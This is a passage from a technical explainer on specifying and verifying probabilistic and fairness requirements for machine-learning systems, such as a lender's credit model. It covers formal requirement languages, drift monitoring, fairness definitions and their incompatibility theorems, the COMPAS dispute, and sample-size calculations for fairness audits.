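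Requirements written in plain English can have the same problem. A system that detects nothing satisfies "In 99% of applications, the system shall detect forged payslips" as long as fewer than 1% of applications contain a forged payslip.

To evaluate the language, Mavridou and colleagues collected 391 requirements. Most came from earlier research and a public benchmark, and 21 came from the aerospace company RTX, for a system that helps aircraft taxi, take off and land. They could express 334 (85%), including all 21 from RTX. Most of the failures were due to limits of the older FRET, such as its inability to express time windows that start later than the present ("between 0.5 and 2 time units from now"). The 85% slightly overstates the tool's coverage, because the researchers had left out requirements that need a logic other than PCTL*.

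Translating requirements into formulas was error-prone even for experts. The researchers automatically checked FRET's formulas on more than 7,000 small random models and found that an early version dropped some requirements if the mode they applied to never ended. Agreeing on the meaning of RTX's requirements took about 30 hours of discussion. One of those requirements asks in English for a probability "greater than 0.99%", but its formal version has 0.9999. Whoever writes the formula is forced to notice such a slip, but has to ask the engineers which number they meant.

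The runway formula specifies a quantity, a threshold and a deadline, but no target population, sampling method or confidence level. RTX checked its formulas against a mathematical model of the system, so its results are only as reliable as the probabilities in that model. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that the system meets the 99.99% requirement, engineers would need 29,956 independent incursions without a miss.

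A small example from Plambeck, Salamati and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines*, keeps probability and confidence apart. They estimated that a simple coffee machine stays out of its error state for 27% of possible five-step input sequences, with a confidence of 45% given the data they had collected. More data would raise the 45% without making the machine any safer. (The machine has only 1,024 such sequences, so here it would have been easier to try them all.)

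### Contracts that return a bound

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) builds the confidence level into the check. It is a tool for verifying physical systems, such as cars and drones, that contain learned components. Engineers divide the system into components and write a contract for each one. A contract has an assumption $A$ and a guarantee $G$, and a run of the system satisfies it if $G$ holds whenever $A$ does. A contract is close to Jackson's relation, with the assumptions about the environment written next to the promised behaviour.

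To verify a contract $C$, the tool returns a number that is meant to lie below the true probability that a run satisfies it. A verification procedure $V$ is sound at confidence $c$ if

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\,V(T,c) \le \mathbb{P}(T \models C)\,\big] \ge c$$

where $T$ is the distribution of runs in the simulated environment, and $T \models C$ means that a run drawn from it satisfies the contract. The inner probability is about the system, and the outer one is about the test. A machine-checked proof returns 1. A series of simulations returns the Clopper–Pearson lower limit. Engineers can also enter an assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification for a sensor.

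The tool then combines the components' contracts. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, both hold with probability at least $p_1 + p_2 - 1$, and the confidence levels multiply. Two contracts at 99%, each with 99.9% confidence, give 98% with 99.8% confidence. For a chain of ten components, each at 99%, the guaranteed probability falls to 90%.

Vin and colleagues combined proof with simulation on a simplified emergency braking system with a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar and laser had guaranteed accuracy in good conditions, which covered 35% of the simulated situations. For those situations, they proved that the distance estimate was accurate enough, and they used all their simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they could guarantee with 99.8% confidence that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59% of runs, compared with 91.55% at the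 same confidence when they simulated every situation. In a similar study of a drone, the combined method raised the bound from 99.61% to 99.81%.

The braking system was the same in both analyses, so the improvement is in what the engineers could show about it. That improvement depends on the sensor guarantees, which they assumed rather than tested. The bounds also hold only for the simulation, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and real roads to future work.

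### A probability model as the requirements document

ScenicProver needs a description of the environment from which to draw its runs. Wiesbrock proposes making such a description the central requirements document. In automated driving, a system's operational design domain is the set of conditions under which it is supposed to work. Engineers already describe these domains with ontologies, which are structured lists of the things that can occur, their properties and their relations. Wiesbrock adds how often each combination occurs and calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology, or PEON.

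In the pet example, 3/7 of the animals are dogs. If a third of dogs are black, a black dog should appear in 1/7 of the test pictures. A railway has far too many combinations of track, signals, weather and people to list this way. Engineers instead give the frequency of each property separately and describe how properties depend on each other, as temperature does on season. An algorithm then calculates the frequencies of the combinations.

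The customer can read this model and object, for example, that it has too little snow. Once both sides agree, the requirement can be as short as "the system shall distinguish dogs from cats in Germany with 90% reliability", because the PEON defines what the dogs and cats in Germany look like. A tester can draw cases from the model without the developer's data. The customer can set a limit for each group of people as well as for the average.

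The proposal replaces a verbal description of the target population with a model that people can inspect. But somebody has to supply the model's frequencies, and a system can pass every test drawn from a wrong model. Wiesbrock wants engineers to keep dividing the domain until the system is equally likely to fail on any case within a class, though he admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically.

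For the lender, a PEON would help mostly with applicants it hasn't met yet, such as those in a region it plans to enter, because it already has a record of everyone who has applied. But if the lender invents a loan application, it has no way of knowing whether the imaginary applicant would repay, whereas an engineer who generates a picture of a black dog for an image classifier knows that the right answer is "dog".

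### What these logics cannot express

The language cannot express some non-functional requirements because PCTL* has no operator for the long-run share of time a service is available, or for accumulated quantities such as energy use. Other logics have these operators, and Mavridou and colleagues hope to support one that handles accumulated quantities.

Fairness, transparency, privacy and security requirements are harder to express this way. PCTL* can compare a probability only with a fixed number. The lender could therefore write that the model shall wrongly flag at most 12% of women who would repay and at most 12% of men who would repay, but not that the two rates shall differ by at most two percentage points. Many fairness requirements take that second form. Differential privacy has the same problem, because it compares the probability of an output with and without one person's data. ScenicProver's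 contracts can't express these comparisons either, because the tool evaluates each run separately.

For transparency, the lender could write that a refused applicant shall receive the reasons within five days with probability 0.99. Someone must measure whether applicants understand the reasons before a formula can refer to their understanding. Security is harder to specify with probabilities because an attacker chooses the inputs. A requirement that holds for 99.99% of ordinary applications offers little protection against someone who searches for an application in the remaining 0.01% and submits it repeatedly.

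### Drift and late answers

A test before release supports a claim about the population at that time. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, distinguishes three ways the population can drift. The inputs can change, as when an advertising campaign attracts younger applicants. The relation between inputs and outcomes can change, as in the earlier example of a recession. The share of defaulters can also change.

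A runtime monitor is a component that checks during operation whether a requirement or assumption still holds. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) justifies such monitors by noting that nobody can validate a system over its whole operating domain in advance. The simplest monitors compare current inputs with those in the test data, a check the lender could run every day.

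Such a monitor would miss the recession. Solozobov injected drift into a set of about 590,000 card transactions and hid the true outcomes for 30 to 180 days. Monitors that did not use the outcomes caught every case in which the inputs changed, but none in which the same inputs began to lead to different outcomes. No monitor without the outcomes would do better, because the inputs have not changed.

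To detect the recession, the lender has to compare predictions with outcomes, but the outcomes arrive late. Under the requirement above, it takes 12 months to find out whether an applicant counts as repaying, so the first results come in just as the period of validity ends. The lender also needs an earlier sign, such as the share of borrowers who miss one of their first three payments, and past data on how well that sign predicts repayment.

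### Testing again and again

Repeating the original test every month once outcomes arrive increases the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a model that is still good enough, and each month's test uses fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%.

Repeating a check as new data are added to the old still raises the risk of a false alarm, because each check could produce one by chance. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a quantity with a true average of 0.6 and calculated an ordinary lower limit that should be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong that often when they calculated it once per sample. When they recalculated it as the data came in, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

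A crude remedy is to ration the risk. The lender could allow the first test a false-alarm risk of 3%, the second 0.8%, and so on down to 0.02% for the twelfth, so that the total never exceeds 5%. This works but makes the later tests very insensitive, because it ignores how much they overlap. Podkopaev and Ramdas use limits designed to hold at all times at once. Their monitor raises an alarm at time $t$ if

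$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where $U_0$ is an upper limit on the error rate before release, $L_t$ is a lower limit on the average error rate since release, and $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the worsening that the lender will tolerate. If the true average never worsens by more than the tolerance, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm stays below a chosen figure such as 5%, however often anyone looks.

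The tolerance separates harmful changes from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it altered ones. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently cause an alarm, but moving them did, although people would probably consider that the mildest of the three changes. A monitor that reacted to any change would have raised an alarm for all three.

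Averaging errors since release makes the monitor slow to detect a change. If the lender's error rate is 10% for two years and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another two years to reach an alarm threshold of 15%, even without statistical uncertainty. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms will eventually happen, but with a 5% risk for each test, the average wait for one is at least 20 time steps.

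The absence of an alarm also does not show that the model meets its requirement. The engineers had to show that the error rate was at most 12% before releasing the model, but a monitor with a fixed limit of 12% raises an alarm only when the data show that the rate is above it. Data compatible with any rate from 9% to 15% show neither. The lender has to decide in advance what to do in that case, and treating it as a failure would be reasonable for a safety-critical system.

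Outcomes can also be scarce because they are expensive to obtain. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to predict the missing outcomes, then uses a small set of true outcomes to measure and subtract the error in those predictions. The limit on false alarms holds even if the predictions are bad, although bad predictions make the monitor slower to detect a harmful shift. The lender could use this method for payslips, where a clerk can look up the correct income for a few each day. It would not help with last month's loans, because the method needs some true outcomes in every round.

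### What engineers report

These methods assume that someone has already specified the data and the monitor. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) asked ten people how they do this for safety-critical systems. The interviewees worked at five companies, mostly in the automotive and telecommunications industries, or in university research.

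Several interviewees said that they choose training data by habit, with little connection to the requirements. One cited the requirement "we shall collect data under varying weather conditions" and asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. A table like the one by Kuwajima and colleagues, with an agreed share for each condition, would answer the question, but the interviewees had no agreed way to set the shares. Five of them found little help in their safety standards. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for cars, sets acceptable failure rates for hardware but not for software.

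Five interviewees had similar difficulty deciding what a monitor should measure and at what value it should step in. Many monitors rely on the model's own confidence score, but nobody could say how this score related to the chance of an error. Monitors also use computing power, which is scarce in a car, and one interviewee said that a second check reduced the number of correct detections. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study with 19 participants at five companies, adds that engineers find it hard to detect when a vehicle has left the conditions it was designed for.

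Ten interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and the companies helped choose whom to interview. Some of the causes are easier to fix than the statistical ones. One engineer could not see inside a model because the supplier refused to reveal the details, but a purchasing contract could require disclosure. Another objected that his industry had moved responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing each safety requirement between the two. If the model must meet a stated error rate of its own, the monitor has less to catch and can be smaller and faster.

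## What must a fairness requirement state, and why can it not demand everything?

Suppose a customer asks for a lending system in which applicants are "treated fairly regardless of their financial background". *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of a requirement too vague to verify. One tester might compare approval rates, while another might compare error rates. "Financial background" could mean income, employment history or address. Taken literally, the requirement would also stop the lender from asking whether an applicant can afford the loan.

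Ramadan and colleagues want a fairness requirement to settle at least four things:

- whom it protects
- which attributes are protected
- which attributes the system may use for a good reason, even if this disadvantages a protected group
- which notion of fairness applies

The lender could protect everyone who applies for a personal loan and choose sex and ethnicity as the protected attributes. If women earn less than men on average, using income will lower their approval rate, but the lender can justify using it because income affects whether people can repay. The notion of fairness is the hardest to choose because the best-known notions conflict.

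### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Removing sex and ethnicity from the data does not ensure fairness, because the remaining data may contain proxies, which are closely correlated with a protected attribute. Ramadan and colleagues mention delivery software that Amazon used in 2016. It excluded some African American neighbourhoods from a free service, although it made no explicit use of customers' ethnicity.

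Removing every proxy as well would leave the lender with few variables to use. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that nearly every commonly used variable is at least partly correlated with group membership, and that some strongly correlated ones are legitimate. The third element on the list matters because someone has to decide which proxies are acceptable.

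Deleting the attribute can even create unfairness. US courts use a tool called COMPAS to score defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who scored seven, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. A judge who relied on the scores would detain some women who were less likely to reoffend than men the judge released. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for women and men.

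*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets premiums by car colour alone overcharges members of that group, while a simple model that also includes ethnicity can correct for the difference.

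### Four ways to compare groups

Group fairness means that some statistic of the decisions is equal across groups, within a tolerance. The table gives four versions for groups $a$ and $b$, assuming the lender refuses everyone the model flags as a likely defaulter.

| Notion | Condition | What must be equal |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(\text{approve} \mid a) = P(\text{approve} \mid b)$ | Approval rate |
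| Equal opportunity | $P(\text{approve} \mid \text{repay}, a) = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{repay}, b)$ | Approval rate among people who would repay |
| Equalized odds | Equal opportunity, and $P(\text{approve} \mid \text{default}, a) = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{default}, b)$ | Approval rates among people who would repay and among people who would default |
| Predictive parity | $P(\text{default} \mid \text{flag}, a) = P(\text{default} \mid \text{flag}, b)$ | Share of flagged applicants who would default |

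Demographic parity expresses the idea that groups should share a benefit equally. It resembles the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be discriminatory without intent to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose high-school diploma requirement for promotion shut out many Black employees and had little to do with the job. Demographic parity is stricter than this doctrine, which forbids only unjustified gaps between groups.

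The lender can check demographic parity from approval rates alone, without knowing who would have repaid. Bargh (2026) also notes this practical advantage in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. But Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing good borrowers carefully from one group and picking almost at random from the other. This could happen by accident if the lender had little data on the second group. And if the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect predictor of repayment would violate demographic parity.

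Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds instead. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. But repayment can itself reflect unfair treatment. If prejudiced employers turn away members of one group, more of that group will default, and under a requirement based on repayment, those defaults count as fair grounds for refusal.

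To estimate the costs, Hardt and colleagues took 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four ethnic groups, and simulated a lender that profits when more than 82% of borrowers repay. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds cost so much because the scores were less accurate for some groups, and the lender had to be as inaccurate about every group as it was about the hardest one to predict. These figures are better evidence of how the requirements rank than of their real costs, because "default" meant missing payments on any account, which was about nine times as common at the usual cut-off as defaulting on a new loan.

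Predictive parity requires a flag to be equally reliable for every group. If 60% of flagged men default but only 30% of flagged women do, loan officers have a reason to treat men's and women's flags differently. Calibration applies the same requirement to every value of a score. Corbett-Davies and Goel show how a bank could exploit calibration by basing its scores only on neighbourhood and ignoring income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank refuses creditworthy minority applicants because they live in poorer areas.

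### Comparing individuals

All four of these notions can hold while the lender treats a particular person absurdly. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects with Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, write it as

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$$

where $d(x,y)$ measures how different two applicants are for the purpose of the decision, $M(x)$ gives the probability of each decision for applicant $x$, and $D$ measures how far apart those probabilities are. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and the lender approves one with probability 0.9, it must approve the other with probability at least 0.8.

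The difficulty is choosing $d$. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. Even with a good $d$, the rule allows a lender to refuse everybody. Ramadan and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which two applicants whose data differ only in protected attributes must get the same decision. This is easy to test, but any model that never sees those attributes will pass, even if it uses proxies for them.

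Counterfactual fairness deals with proxies by asking what would have happened to the same person in another group. Kusner and colleagues require that, for an applicant from group $a$ with other data $x$, and for every other group $a'$ and every possible prediction $y$,

$$P(\hat Y_{a'} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat Y_a = y \mid x, a)$$

where $\hat Y_{a'}$ is the prediction the applicant would have received as a member of group $a'$. Working this out means changing the group and everything that follows from it, while keeping the background factors that nobody observes the same. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) gives the example of a man with a 60% chance of a loan, and asks whether he would have had the same chance as a woman. Changing one field in his application does not answer this, because prejudice in the job market might also have lowered his income.

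The lender therefore needs a causal model, an account of what influences what. Two experts with different causal models can reach opposite verdicts on the same decision. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that someone must first choose which hypothetical worlds to consider.

### The incompatibility theorem

It would be convenient to require all the group measures at once. Simple arithmetic rules this out in most cases, as Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. The usual statement of her result treats the bad outcome as the "positive" one, so here a false positive is an applicant who would repay but whom the model flags. (This reverses the labels in the earlier confusion matrix.)

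Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share who would default. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of defaulters the model misses, so it catches a fraction $p(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ of the group. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the model's precision for defaults, so each correct flag comes with $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$ wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the wrong flags as a fraction of the group. Dividing by $1-p$, the share who would repay, gives the false positive rate:

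$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \times (1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

Now take two groups of 1,000 applicants, with base rates of 50% and 20%, and require a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

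People who would repay are four times as likely to be refused if they belong to the first group. No algorithm can make these refusal rates equal while keeping the other two figures equal, unless the groups have the same base rate or the model never flags anyone wrongly.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that each group's average score equals its base rate $p$. Suppose also that defaulters have the same average score $m_1$ in both groups, and repayers the same average score $m_0$. Then each group must satisfy

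$$p = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0, \quad\text{or}\quad p\,(1-m_1) = (1-p)\,m_0$$

Two different values of $p$ can satisfy this only if $m_1 = 1$ and $m_0 = 0$, which means prediction is perfect. The result also applies to human decision-makers, so replacing the model with loan officers would not avoid it.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another one. This is a good reason not to treat a passed checklist as proof of fairness. The checklist can still be useful, though, because the violated criterion may compare the groups on a combination of features that has no moral importance.

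### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk by COMPAS. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both findings were correct, but ProPublica was testing for equal error rates and Northpointe for predictive parity.

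In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Her formula implies that if the positive predictive value and false negative rate are equal for both groups, the false positive rate is about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. She estimated that equalising the false positive rates while keeping the positive predictive values equal would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

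A written requirement would have specified which measure the courts should check, but it could not have corrected the data. The records show only who was caught reoffending, and American police at the time solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If offenders in one group are more likely to be caught, both sides' figures are misleading.

### Tolerances

One reply to the theorem is that exact equality is unnecessary. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. With small tolerances and a moderate difference in base rates, they found many models that nearly equalised FPR, FNR and PPV, including in experiments on five real datasets. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, developed a method that adjusts a model's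 decisions to nearly satisfy three conflicting fairness notions.

The lender's original model has an FPR of 10%, an FNR of 40% and a PPV of 40% at a base rate of 10%. In a group where 15% default, an FPR of 13%, an FNR of 43% and a PPV of 43.6% are arithmetically possible, so every gap between the two groups could be under four points. The groups in the table above differ too much for gaps this small. If the first group's figures stay the same and the second group's error rates are within five points of them, the second group's PPV cannot exceed 58.6%, compared with 80% in the first.

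Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that nearly satisfying their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Bell and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because "nearly" can cover many practical cases. The lender should therefore estimate its base rates before it chooses a tolerance.

### Choosing by harm

If the lender cannot equalise every measure, it can equalise the rate of the error that does the most harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a medical screening test that leads to further checks, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive imprisons someone who would not have offended. In lending, this reasoning favours equal opportunity, because the lender's mistake harms the applicant it wrongly refuses.

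Corbett-Davies and Goel reject equal error rates and recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, then applying one cut-off to everybody. If a repaid loan earns the lender €500 and a default costs it €4,500, the lender breaks even at a default risk of $500/(500+4{,}500)$, or 10%, and refuses anyone above that.

Requiring equal error rates can conflict with treating equally risky applicants the same, even when every risk estimate is exact. Suppose a lender's applicants each have a default risk of either 5% or 20%, and that 20% of applicants in one group are high-risk, compared with 50% in another. Refusing all high-risk applicants turns away 17% of those who would repay in the first group and 46% in the second, although everyone with the same risk gets the same decision. To equalise these rates, the lender would have to apply different standards to equally risky people.

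The argument is strongest when the estimates are accurate. A lender with little data on a small group will estimate its members' risk crudely and refuse many who would repay. Hardt and colleagues point out that a single cut-off gives the lender little incentive to improve those estimates, whereas equal opportunity makes the lender bear the losses from its own uncertainty.

### Changing the decision or the system

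The lender can also reduce the harm that a wrong flag causes. Chouldechova considered a policy under which people labelled high risk receive a penalty $t_{\max}$ and everyone else $t_{\min}$. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between groups $b$ and $w$ is

$$\Delta = (t_{\max} - t_{\min})(\mathrm{FPR}_b - \mathrm{FPR}_w)$$

so it shrinks with the stakes as well as with the gap in error rates. If a flag led to a two-day review instead of a refusal, the 15-point gap in the table would cost people in the first group an extra 0.3 days on average. This works only if the loan officers' final decisions are fair, so the requirement has to cover those too.

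Better predictions also help. If the lender found data that raised the PPV in both groups from 80% to 95% without changing the FNR, the false positive rates would fall to 4.2% and 1.1%. Base rates can change too. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a classifier doesn't affect people's behaviour. For instance, a lender that charges flagged borrowers more interest may cause some of the defaults it predicted.

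### What the rates leave out

Two systems can have identical statistics but differ in fairness. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases to show this. In one, the most accurate score depends on ethnicity or a stand-in for it, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it depends only on wealth. The scores, outcomes and group memberships have the same distribution in both cases, so no test based only on these can distinguish the cases.

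Another problem arises when one model's output feeds into another model. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank that checks new customers for money laundering, using nationality and place of birth as the law allows. The risk score from this check goes into the model that sets credit limits, which therefore depends on nationality even though nationality is not one of its input fields. A team that examined the two models separately could miss this dependence, but a requirement restricting which data may flow into the credit model would prevent it.

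Rates also do not measure procedure or redress. They are the same whether or not a refused applicant can see the reasons, correct a mistake or have someone reconsider the case. Procedure and redress therefore need their own requirements, most of which engineers can specify as ordinary functions.

### A complete requirement for the lender

Combining Ramadan and colleagues' four elements with the earlier parts of a probabilistic requirement gives the following, with invented limits:

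> This requirement protects everyone who applies for a personal loan of up to €20,000. The protected attributes are sex and ethnicity. The model may use income, debts and payment history, even where these differ between groups, because they bear directly on the ability to repay. It shall not use postcode, first name or the money-laundering score. Among applicants who would go 12 months without a payment more than 90 days late, the lender shall refuse at most 12% in each group, counting decisions after any review by a loan officer. Refusal rates among these applicants shall differ by at most 3 percentage points between women and men, and between any two ethnic groups. The engineers shall show this with 95% confidence on a random sample of applicants who received a loan regardless of the decision. They shall also report the share of flagged applicants in each group who defaulted, but this requirement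 sets no limit on that share. The result is valid for 12 months from release, or until the lender changes its products or advertising. The lender shall not release a system that fails. If a released system stops meeting the requirement, the lender shall stop using the model to refuse applicants until a new version passes. A refused applicant may correct their data and have a second loan officer reconsider the case within ten days. If the lender finds it made a mistake, it shall offer the loan on the original terms.

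This requirement defines fairness as equal opportunity with a tolerance. The 12% limit stops the lender from achieving equality by refusing everyone. The tolerance still lets the lender refuse 30 more of every 1,000 good borrowers in one group than in another, and the people affected may well dispute that figure. The requirement also does not protect combinations of characteristics, such as women from one ethnic group, which would need larger samples. Checking the requirement takes data on ethnicity that the law may not let the lender collect.

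### The fairness metamodel

A formal notation can make it harder to omit parts of such a requirement. *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (Mendez and Kampik, 2025) describes any fairness question using agents, resources and the attributes of each. An outcome is a list of who receives what, and a fairness measure gives every possible outcome a value from 0 (unfair) to 1 (fair).

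In one loan example, six people, A to F, apply. D, E and F have a protected attribute, while B, C, E and F have an attribute that is essential for getting a loan. If the lender approves A, B, E and F, it satisfies group fairness, because it approves two of the three applicants with the protected attribute and two of the three without it. It violates individual fairness, because B and C both have the essential attribute but only B gets a loan. Approving B, C, E and F would satisfy both measures, which is possible because the essential attribute is equally common in the two groups.

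Mendez and Kampik also provide Tiles, a set of software blocks that engineers can connect to build a measure and run it on data. Two parties can then compute their rival definitions of fairness on the same outcome, which would have clarified the COMPAS dispute sooner. The metamodel doesn't help the parties choose between the definitions, and Mendez and Kampik have tried it only on toy examples and general-purpose measures.

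A formal measure can also differ from the fairness criterion it is named after. Mendez and Kampik's measure for equalized odds, based on COMPAS, calculates the correlation between belonging to the protected group and being wrongly labelled high risk. It counts wrong labels among all defendants instead of among those who did not reoffend, and it ignores reoffenders wrongly labelled low risk. Suppose that 50% of one group and 20% of the other reoffend, and that 10% of the non-reoffenders in each group are wrongly labelled high risk. The false positive rates are equal, but 5% of the first group and 8% of the second are wrongly labelled, so the measure would indicate bias.

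## How can a team show that a model meets a fairness requirement?

Suppose the lender requires the true positive rates of women and men to differ by at most five percentage points. The true positive rate here is the share of creditworthy applicants (those who would repay) whom the model approves. If the engineers test the model on a sample and find no statistically significant difference between the two rates, they cannot conclude from this that the model complies.

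Suppose the sample contained 100 creditworthy men and 100 creditworthy women, and the model approved 80 of the men and 70 of the women. If the true rates were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time. Statisticians conventionally call a result significant only if that figure is below 5%, so the engineers are right that the difference is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the data are compatible with equal rates and also with a gap four times the tolerance.

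A very large sample can cause the opposite mistake. With 100,000 people in each group and approval rates of 80% and 79%, the difference is highly statistically significant. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.6 to 1.4 points, so the model clearly complies.

### Detecting a gap and ruling one out

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, which the tester rejects only if the data would be surprising under it. The engineers' null hypothesis was that the rates are equal, so a small sample made it easier for the model to pass. To show compliance, they have to use the null hypothesis that the gap is larger than five points and collect enough data to reject it.

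*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a choice about the burden of proof. An "optimist" presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, while a "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) recommends the optimist's test for external auditors, who want to be able to conclude that a model is unfair, but notes that a company auditing itself may prefer the pessimist's test. If a requirement makes engineers demonstrate fairness before release, they need the pessimist's test.

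Singh and colleagues also give a formula for the size of the sample. For two groups of equal size, the number of creditworthy people an external auditor needs in each is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(\tau-U_{\text{tol}})^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true positive rates the auditor expects, $\tau$ is the gap between them, and $U_{\text{tol}}$ is the largest gap the null hypothesis allows. The risk of a false alarm is $\alpha$, and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of detecting the gap. With rates of 0.80 and 0.75, a $U_{\text{tol}}$ of zero, a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, the auditor needs about 1,090 creditworthy applicants per group.

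That test can establish that the rates differ, but the lender tolerates a gap of up to five percentage points. To show that a model with rates of 80% and 73% breaks the requirement, the auditor has to set $U_{\text{tol}}$ to 0.05, and then needs a sample of about 7,000 per group.

Showing compliance takes an equivalence test. The engineers calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap and pass the model only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points. The interval misses the true gap about 5% of the time on each side, so a model that breaks the tolerance has at most about a 5% chance of passing. The sample needed to give a good model an 80% chance of passing depends heavily on its true gap (the higher rate is 80% in each row):

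| True gap | Creditworthy applicants needed per group |
|---|---|
| None | 1,100 |
| 2 points | 2,280 |
| 3 points | 5,210 |
| 4 points | 21,170 |

If the true gap equals the five-point tolerance, no sample is large enough to show that the model complies. Engineers who adjust a model until its gap just fits the tolerance should therefore not expect to prove compliance.

These figures count only creditworthy applicants. If a fifth of each group is creditworthy, the team must multiply them by five, so it needs about 5,500 applicants per group even if the model has no gap. If the share differs between groups, equal samples require more applicants than necessary. Singh and colleagues show that the team needs the fewest applicants when it samples each group in proportion to the standard deviation of its measured rate. When 20% of one group and 80% of the other are creditworthy, and the model approves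 the same share of both, the team should sample twice as many people from the first group.

### Small groups and many groups

The lender may also want to protect smaller groups, such as women over 60 from one ethnic minority. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how large a group must be for a test of unequal approval rates to detect a disadvantage. If the model refuses 30% of all applicants, a group of ten shows a statistically significant disadvantage only if the model refuses at least six of its members. If it refuses 50% of all applicants, it has to refuse nine of the ten. At 90%, even refusing every member is significant only if the group has at least 35 people. Groups below the minimum size are in what Ferrara and colleagues call the "no-power" zone, where no pattern of refusals could count as evidence of discrimination.

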